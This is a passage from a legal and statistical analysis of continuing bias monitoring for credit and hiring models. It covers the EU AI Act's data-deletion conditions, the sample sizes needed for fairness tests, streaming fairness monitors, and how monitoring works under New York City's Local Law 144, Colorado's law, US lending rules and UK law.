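Using a statistics office fits well with condition (d) of Article 4a, the ban on access by other parties. DUO sent age, education and case outcomes, none of which is special category data, and received totals in return. The data on origin stayed with the office that already held them. Most of the legal risk lies in the totals, which must not allow anyone to work out an individual's origin.

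It is harder to say whether a private auditor is one of the "other parties" in the AI Act. The bank might argue that an auditor working on its instructions is not, because the GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes such contractors. But the AI Act's wording is different, and the legislators may have meant something broader.

For secure multiparty computation, the answer depends on whether a random-looking number counts as ethnicity data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. The equality body could argue that its numbers are meaningless without the bank's, but the two were set up to work together and could recover every applicant's group if they chose to. The bank has a better argument on condition (d) itself, because applicants send the equality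 body its numbers directly and the bank passes on no ethnicity data.

Randomised answers need not leave the bank, so they raise no problem under condition (d). Like BISG, they raise the question of whether a probability about a named person is special category data. The bank has a somewhat stronger case here that it is not, because the applicant took part knowingly and can plausibly deny any single answer. But the bank asked the question to learn about ethnicity, and an answer that raises the probability from 20% to 43% is informative. The safest course would be to treat the answers as special category data and delete them after calculating the totals.

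Condition (a) could make these methods mandatory, because it allows the use of real special category data only as a last resort. If a statistics office can supply anonymous totals that answer the question, a public body will struggle to justify collecting students' ethnicity itself. But the alternative has to be effective. Noisy or rounded totals may be good enough for a group of 2,000 but useless for one of 40, and a synthetic copy made in 2027 cannot be used to detect a shift in 2029. In those cases the bank has a good argument for collecting real data.

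Even then, condition (b) requires state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. If a bank could calculate approval rates for each ethnic group with secure multiparty computation at reasonable cost, it might have to explain why it kept a readable list of applicants' ethnicity instead.

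## How much fresh group data continuing oversight needs

A bank that has deleted its ethnicity data must ask new applicants for their ethnicity each time it repeats its bias test. The number depends on the size of the gap it wants to detect and the size of the minority. When both are small, the bank must ask tens of thousands of applicants.

### The sample for a single test

If *p*A and *p*B are the approval rates of two groups, the number of people needed in each group is

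*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*A(1 − *p*A) + *p*B(1 − *p*B)] ÷ (*p*A − *p*B)².

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% error level, meaning the test wrongly finds a gap 5% of the time when none exists. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of this size if it exists. For approval rates of 30% and 25%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.3975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 people per group.

If group B makes up 5% of applicants, the bank has to ask about 25,000 people to find 1,250 members. That would also give it 23,750 answers from everyone else, which make the comparison more precise, so it needs fewer people from group B. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a version of the formula for groups of unequal size. Under that version, a bank that uses every answer needs about 12,500 applicants, including about 620 from group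 B.

The table applies both formulas to other cases. The last three columns show how many applicants the bank has to ask in total.

| Approval rates | People per group, if equal | Group B is 20% of applicants | Group B is 5% | Group B is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 290 | 830 | 2,700 | 12,700 |
| 30% and 25% | 1,250 | 3,800 | 12,500 | 60,000 |
| 30% and 27% | 3,550 | 10,900 | 36,000 | 174,000 |

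A yearly sample of 3,000 would therefore reveal a 10-point gap for a group that makes up 5% of applicants, but would probably miss a 5-point gap.

Singh and colleagues point out that an auditor can save effort by choosing how many people to sample from each group. A bank without ethnicity data cannot do this, because it has to ask people before it knows which group they belong to.

Estimating error rates takes larger samples than estimating approval rates because each error rate uses only part of the sample. The true positive rate, for example, counts only the people who would repay. In an example with US census data, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people to test for the gap in true positive rates as for the gap in selection rates.

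A tolerance also raises the number of people needed. If the bank is allowed a gap of up to 3 points and the true gap is 5, the test has to distinguish 5 from 3 rather than from zero, which takes about six times as many people.

### Small deployers and combined attributes

A lender with 2,000 applicants a year would need more than six years to collect 12,500 answers, and by then it would probably have changed its model. With one year's applicants, it could reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more for a 5% minority. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of group sizes too small for a test to show unfairness. For small groups he uses Bayesian inference, which expresses the uncertainty better but does not make up for the missing data.

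*Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) describes the same problem in higher education, where test sets rarely exceed 2,000 records, and suggests pooling data from several sites. Lenders that license the same credit model could test it by pooling their group totals, without sharing anyone's ethnicity. But pooling can hide a gap caused by how one lender uses the model. If one of ten equally large lenders had a 10-point gap and the others had none, the pooled gap would be about 1 point.

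Combining attributes makes the groups smaller still. If half of a 5% minority are women, the bank needs about 24,000 applicants to detect a 5-point gap between them and everyone else. If a tenth of those women are disabled, it needs about 236,000 to detect the same gap for the disabled women. More groups also mean more tests. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Testing at the 0.25% level instead lowers that chance to about 5% but nearly doubles the sample needed.

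### When people choose whether to answer

A large sample can still give the wrong answer if the decision affects who replies, and asking more people would only make the bank more confident in that answer. Suppose the bank approves 250 of 1,000 applicants from group B, and 60% of the approved applicants state their ethnicity but only 40% of the rejected ones do. The bank gets 150 answers from approved applicants and 300 from rejected ones, so it measures an approval rate of 33%. If group A's true rate is 30% and its members answer equally often whatever the decision, the bank sees a 3-point gap in group B's favour when the true gap is 5 points against it.

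Singh and colleagues warn of selective responses but do not measure them. The closest evidence comes from health records. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* found that nearly three in four patients in a US dataset had their race reported late, that the rate of delay varied by race, and that these delays could distort estimates of disparities. Late reporting differs from refusal, but both leave an auditor with data on an unrepresentative part of the population.

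The bank can reduce the problem by asking applicants before it decides, although those who expect a rejection may still be less willing to answer. It can also compare approval rates between applicants who answered and those who did not. That check is weak for a small minority, because even a large distortion among 5% of applicants barely changes the overall rates.

### Monitors that keep only counts

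To track demographic parity between two groups, the bank needs only four running totals: the applicants and approvals in each. After each decision, software adds one to the relevant totals and discards the applicant's ethnicity, so the bank doesn't have to store a sample until the end of a test. If the bank has approved 12 of 40 applicants from group B and then approves the group's next applicant, its approval rate for the group rises from 30% to 13/41, or 31.7%.

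This nearly eliminates storage, but the bank still has to ask for ethnicity continuously, which is harder to justify under Article 4a than running separate tests. The bank should also release the totals only in large batches, because frequent updates can reveal an individual's group.

*FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents software for this kind of tracking. A user writes a fairness condition in one line, such as a maximum gap between two approval rates, and the program plots the rates and raises an alarm when the gap exceeds the limit. The researchers applied it to Google Play Store data for December 2025 from a public EU database of content moderation decisions. Automated systems made over 90% of the decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but their share for German content often fell below 80%. This comparison needed no personal data because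 platforms report the language of the content. For lending, someone would have to supply each applicant's group, and the paper leaves privacy protections for such data to future work.

FairMon can limit early false alarms by combining the data with a starting assumption. If the user assumes a 50% approval rate with the weight of 24 applicants, two approvals among the first three applicants give an estimate of (2 + 12)/(3 + 24), or 52%, rather than 67%. The user must choose the weight and the alarm limit, and the method does not guarantee any particular rate of false alarms. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues tested an earlier version on simulated university applications in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025). With one choice of settings, it raised 1,031 alarms over 200,000 applications, even though the simulated admissions procedure was designed to accept men and women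 at equal rates.

A running average also reacts slowly to drift. If the bank has approved 30% of 10,000 applicants from group B and the rate then falls to 20%, the average is still 29.1% after another 1,000 applicants. FairMon can calculate rates over a recent period instead. The bank could do the same by keeping separate totals for each month, but each month's figure would then be based on far fewer people.

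### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A 5% error level applies to one test. A bank that runs an independent test every month on a perfectly fair model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²) and a 95% chance within five years. Repeatedly checking the same growing sample also raises the risk of a false alarm, especially if the bank stops as soon as a result looks significant.

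A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after each new observation, with a stated probability that *every* interval contains the true value. In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) built monitors that use confidence sequences and compared them with monitors whose 95% guarantee applies only to each interval separately. They prove that the second type, if run forever, can be certain to produce an interval that misses the true value.

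The stronger guarantee has wider margins of error. Under Cano and colleagues' formulas for an unchanging approval rate, the margin after 1,250 decisions is 3.8 percentage points for a single look and 8.5 points when the guarantee covers all looks. The bank has to add the two groups' margins to get the margin for the gap between them. If it measured a gap of 5 points, it would need about 16,600 people in each group to rule out a zero gap, 13 times as many as for a single test. These formulas are cautious, and other methods need less data.

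The guarantees of Henzinger and colleagues also assume that lending is a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities of the next event depend only on the current state, and that those probabilities never change. A bank whose applicants are changing does not meet these conditions. If the monitor cannot observe the whole state, for example because it lacks credit scores, the process must also have settled into its long-run pattern, and the user needs an upper limit on how long it takes to settle (its mixing time). For the simplest measures, a mixing time of 10 steps makes the margin more than nine times as wide as it would be for independent decisions.

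Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that tolerates some kinds of change. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. An auditor starts with one imaginary euro.
2. She takes one applicant from each group and stakes, say, 12.5% of her money on the model favouring group A. Her euro becomes €1.125 if the model approved only the applicant from group A and €0.875 if it approved only the one from group B. Otherwise it stays the same.
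3. She adjusts the size and direction of her stake using the results so far, and repeats the bet with a new pair.
4. If she ever reaches €20, she reports a gap.

If the model approves both groups equally often, the auditor gains nothing on average, and her chance of ever reaching €20 is at most 1 in 20. With approval rates of 30% and 25%, a fixed stake of 12.5% is the best choice, and she reaches €20 after a little under 1,000 pairs on average. An auditor who does not know the rates needs longer because she has to find a good stake. She can stop as soon as she has enough evidence, and she needs to keep only her balance and a few running figures, not the ethnicity of earlier applicants.

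Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Uncorrected tests occasionally found a gap sooner, but only with a false alarm rate of around 50% or more. One correction halves the error level for every new test, so a bank that starts at 2.5% would use 0.0012% by the twelfth. Tests with this correction were usually slower than betting to find a gap.

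The limit on false alarms still holds if the model or the population changes, provided the gap stays at zero. The betting test will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open, but it may miss one that closes again. The method can also correct for a sample that the auditor deliberately made uneven, for example by asking more people in some regions. This correction requires knowing, at least within limits, how likely each person was to be included, so it doesn't work for refusals when nobody knows how likely each person was to refuse.

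According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Amazon's commercial tool SageMaker Clarify recalculates bias measures for each scheduled period and raises an alert if that period's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. The paper proposes adding up small excesses across periods instead. With a tolerance of 3 points, a 4-point gap in one month might look like chance, but four such months, each 1 point over, add up to an excess of 4 points. This helps detect a bias that returns slowly, although the user still has to decide how large a total should trigger an alarm.

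### When outcomes arrive months or years later

The bank can count an applicant's ethnicity towards its approval rates and delete it the same day, but to measure error rates it has to keep the ethnicity data until it knows the outcome.

In a 2025 study, Baumeister and colleagues replayed data from COMPAS, a US tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend within two years. The monitor held each person's group and risk score for 730 days, checked whether the person had reoffended, added the result to the group totals and closed the record. It could not assess false positives for the first two years. Once results started to arrive, it took less than a month to detect that false positive rates for Black and White defendants differed by more than the 10-point limit. The researchers consider the wait minor because such tools stay in use for a long time, but courts would have used the scores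 throughout those two years.

A bank that makes three-year loans to 1,000 new borrowers a month would have to hold ethnicity data on 36,000 people at any time to calculate error rates by ethnicity. The deletion rule may not allow this. If the bank corrects a gap in approval rates in the first month, it arguably has to delete the data long before it can calculate error rates.

The bank could instead ask borrowers for their ethnicity again once their loans end, but whether they repaid may affect whether they answer. Suppose 20% of borrowers in group B and 10% in group A default, and in each group half of those who repaid answer but only a quarter of those who defaulted do. The bank would measure default rates of about 11% and 5%, a gap of about 6 points instead of the true 10. Missed payments in the first six months would give an earlier signal, but they may predict later default better in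 one group than in another. These methods provide no outcomes for rejected applicants, so the bank has to predict them, as Valdrighi and colleagues do.

### Triggers that need no group labels

Each test requires thousands of answers, so the bank needs to decide when one is worthwhile. The easiest trigger to observe is a model update. The bank can run the old and new versions on the same applicants and count how many decisions differ, without knowing anyone's group. If the update changes 0.1% of decisions and group B makes up 5% of applicants, the gap in approval rates cannot move by more than 0.1/5, or 2 points, for those applicants. If it changes 1% of decisions, the gap could move by up to 20 points, and a new test is easier to justify. But frequent updates can outpace the tests, since a comprehensive audit in a regulated setting can take several months, according to Ajarra and Basu. A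 bank that relies on this trigger will also miss changes in the applicants and updates that a supplier does not announce.

Input drift, a change in the mix of applications, is another possible trigger. Lenders often measure it with the population stability index. For each category, they multiply the change in its share by the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then add up the results. A common rule treats a total above 0.2 as a significant shift. The index can miss a large change in a small group. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of applicants, and an app launch cuts the share of them with long credit histories from 75% to 25%, while the majority's share stays at 75%. The overall share falls only to 72.5%, and the index is about 0.003. In the earlier example, the same shift among good applicants cut the minority's true positive rate by 10 points.

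Input monitoring also misses changes in who repays if the applications look the same. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested this on about 590,000 online transactions, with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days before anyone knew which were fraudulent. A combination of signals that don't need fraud labels detected every shift in the inputs, but none of the cases in which only the link between inputs and fraud changed. Solozobov also warns that methods that estimate a model's accuracy from its own predicted risks tend to be too optimistic when that link changes. The study did not test fairness, but input monitoring would likewise miss the effect of the rent rise, which made group B's applicants default more often without changing their applications.

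Repayments would eventually reveal such a change, but only faintly. If 10 more of every 100 people in a 5% minority default, the default rate among all applicants rises by half a percentage point. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for loan models that deliberately ignores changes in the total number of defaults each month and instead tests whether differences in predicted risk still match differences in actual defaults. It would suit a lender that wants to avoid false alarms in a recession, but it could miss a rise in one group's defaults if the model's ranking of applicants by risk still held overall.

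Current rules time audits by the calendar or by changes to the system. Liu argues that an audit is due once different parts of a market start to move at different rates, as house prices did in Cook County. A bank could similarly track rents and unemployment by district. If rents rose mainly where many members of group B live, the bank would run a test well before the loans defaulted.

Market data can show that fairness may have changed, but not whether it got worse. In Cook County's southern suburbs, fairness had improved. Because such data do not describe individuals, the trigger would work best for groups concentrated in particular areas or jobs. It would help little with sexual orientation or many disabilities, which district figures barely reflect.

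Complaints can reveal some of the remaining cases, but a rejected applicant rarely knows how the bank treated similar people from other groups. A gap that grows within a small, scattered minority, while the model and the market stay the same, may not set off any of these triggers. To find it, the bank would have to test regularly without a specific reason, and it is uncertain whether Article 4a allows that.

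## Whether monitoring continues where no such deletion rule applies

Monitoring for bias is patchy in New York City, Colorado, US lending and the United Kingdom, although none of them orders organisations to delete group data once they have corrected a bias. Monitoring is most regular where an outside body demands the figures. These cases allow a rough comparison, since monitoring should be more common where no deletion rule applies if that rule keeps organisations from monitoring.

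### What New York City's audits must calculate

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows employers to use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor has to do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. These rows come from an example in the city's rules:

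| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |

The audit measures demographic parity but cannot test for equalised odds, because nobody records which applicants would have done the job well. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to change or drop a tool that does badly, although ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

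As in lending, a few decisions can change the result for a small group. If the tool had selected two fewer Native American applicants, their ratio would have been 0.75, below the four-fifths rule's 0.8 warning threshold. Because they make up less than 2% of applicants, the auditor may leave out their impact ratio but must still publish their number of applicants and selection rate.

The law does not require employers to ask applicants for their race or sex. The auditor leaves out anyone whose group is unknown and reports how many people were left out (250 in the city's example). The city also forbids auditors from using inferred data to fill the gap, which rules out BISG. An employer with too little data for a statistically significant audit can use data pooled from other employers, or "test data", for which the city has set no requirements.

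If all 250 of those people were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio for Black applicants would be 0.51 instead of 0.84. If the tool had selected them all, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, and the ratio for White applicants would fall to 0.79. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figure alone doesn't show how far the true result is from either.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, ran this kind of calculation on real audits. They collected all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 83% of these lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In several, this information was missing for far more applicants than it was recorded for. Where an audit gave the number of unknown applicants, the researchers treated them all as members of one group, then another, and found that 70% of the impact ratios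 could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

Some audits barely tested anything. About 16% of the reports used test data, and in at least one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator.

### How many employers publish an audit, and how many repeat it

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

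The other 253 did not necessarily break the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this test, so two companies with the same software can reach different answers. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer had to conduct one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance." Of 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs.

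There is better evidence that some employers hide bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer might reasonably decide that publishing is riskier than not publishing, because the researchers estimate that the city can fine it at most about $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on its published figures could cost much more.

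The tools look worse in the larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, where 53% of the audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because a single audit can report dozens of ratios.

Repeat audits matter most for monitoring over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Even when both reports existed, they were difficult to compare. Some new reports seemed to cover the same period as the old ones, and without a version number it was hard to tell whether a ratio had moved because the tool had changed. Some employers or auditors had also posted the new report at the old web address, overwriting the earlier figures. This leaves a supervisor without a history of the gap between groups, even though nobody ordered its deletion.

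The city did little to check compliance. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called the system "ineffective". Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits.

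Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did not routinely check whether employers had repeated their audits. (They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect strict enforcement.) The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to start monitoring the yearly requirement, but declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. Its record may improve, since the law firm WilmerHale tells clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general, now that it has more money and staff.

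### Colorado dropped its yearly assessments before they began

Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further than New York City's law. Liu notes that it required an impact assessment when an organisation introduced a system, every year after that, and within 90 days of a substantial modification. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. According to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026), a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April, and the governor signed a replacement in May. No organisation ever had to carry out the assessments, so Colorado provides no evidence on whether they would have worked.

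The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives rights to individuals but doesn't require impact assessments or comparisons between groups. A bank that uses a covered system to help decide to refuse someone a loan must explain the system's role within 30 days. If the applicant asks, the bank must let her correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. But a reviewer who sees only one file can't tell whether the model rejects creditworthy members of one group more often than those of other groups.

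Two of the new duties would help a bank that wanted to monitor. Developers must tell customers about updates likely to affect a system's outputs, so a bank that licenses a model should no longer miss a change by its supplier. Developers and deployers must also keep records for at least three years. These may include version numbers and change logs. A Colorado bank may therefore know which version was used for each decision and when a new test was needed, but it would not be required to run one.

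### Two kinds of lending in the United States

US rules on collecting group data depend on the type of loan. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, and to report the answers with the lending decision. The government publishes much of this data every year. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally forbids lenders to ask about race.

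Outsiders therefore know far more about mortgages than about car or personal loans. Chen and colleagues could measure mortgage approval gaps using recorded race, but the case against the car lender Ally Bank and the audit of personal loans by Coots and colleagues had to rely on estimates of race.

The mortgage reports can reveal a gap in approval rates, but they cannot be used to test for equalised odds or calibration because they do not record whether borrowers repaid. After decades of reporting, lenders still reject Black applicants more often than White ones, partly because incomes and debts differ.

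Some American lenders' compliance teams test their models with estimates of race when they have no recorded data. Regulation B lets a lender ask about race for a "self-test" of its own compliance, and bars use of the results against a lender that corrects any likely violation. The practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed still described estimates as the usual method, which suggests that permission to collect data changes little by itself.

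Lenders seem to run these tests because they fear discrimination cases, including cases over unintended effects. That pressure is weakening. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the fair-lending rules, proposed removing liability for unintended effects from Regulation B. It also proposed narrowing a rule that would make lenders collect the race of small-business owners, after already postponing the rule's start. If lenders now test less, even though they have the same data as before, that will be good evidence that the legal incentive mattered more than the data.

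### The United Kingdom allows continuing review

The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation where this is necessary for "identifying or keeping under review" whether groups receive equal opportunity or treatment, a permission that the EU's legislators left out. Organisations may not use the data to make decisions about the particular person, the processing must not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and they must stop if the person objects in writing. No rule requires them to delete the data once they have corrected a bias, although the general limit on storing personal data for longer than necessary still applies.

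A British bank could therefore repeat its ethnicity test every year without arguing that each round concerned a new bias. But the act does not require it to test. The Equality Act 2010 does require public bodies to consider how their work affects different groups, but even their testing can leave large gaps. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that the Department for Work and Pensions had checked a benefit-fraud detection model for disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and had found some. It had not yet analysed race, sex, religion or sexual orientation.

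### What else stands in the way

In all these places, the lack of an effective duty to monitor explains more of the missing monitoring than any rule about data. For example, *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight*, from BABL AI, another firm that sells audits, reports that none of the New York State agencies in a separate review by the Comptroller had regularly audited its AI systems for bias. By contrast, mortgage lenders report every year because the law requires it, and Meta measured racial gaps in its advertising under a court-supervised settlement. But both requirements came with a way to get group data, so the effect of the duty is hard to separate from the effect of the data.

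A duty to publish can also give employers a reason to avoid testing. Local Law 144 exposes an employer to lawsuits over its own results, and *Null Compliance* points out that no federal body has offered protection to employers who publish them. Regulation B protects the results but leaves the test voluntary. A bank would have less reason to avoid a test if the law required it to run one and report the result to a supervisor, who gave it time to correct any gap before anyone could use the figures in court. No law in these four comparisons combines these features.

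Some obstacles to monitoring would remain under any law. Many applicants do not state their race, and one example in the New York City rules includes combined groups of only four people. Testing groups this small costs money and may still be inconclusive.

### Why this does not clear the deletion rule

Weak monitoring where no deletion rule applies shows that keeping the data is not enough, but deleting it could still do harm. Suppose that 10 of 100 banks would repeat their ethnicity test if they lawfully could, and that deletion stops six of them. The rule then accounts for only six of the 96 banks that do not test, but it has prevented more than half of the monitoring that would have taken place. These numbers are hypothetical, and no study has measured the real ones.

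The other obstacles may also shrink. From December 2027, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk credit models to monitor their systems. New York City can respond to weak compliance by inspecting more employers, many of which hold their applicants' answers to demographic questions. A European supervisor that inspected more banks might find them willing to run the test but without the ethnicity data it requires.

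South Wales Police used facial recognition to search crowds for wanted people, and deleted everyone else's images almost at once to protect them. In 2020, the Court of Appeal accepted that this deletion made it impossible to check the race or sex of the people whom the cameras had scanned without raising an alert. It still ruled that the force had breached its equality duty, because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of unacceptable bias. The force could fix this without keeping images of passers-by, and it and London's police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software on volunteers whose ethnicity was known.
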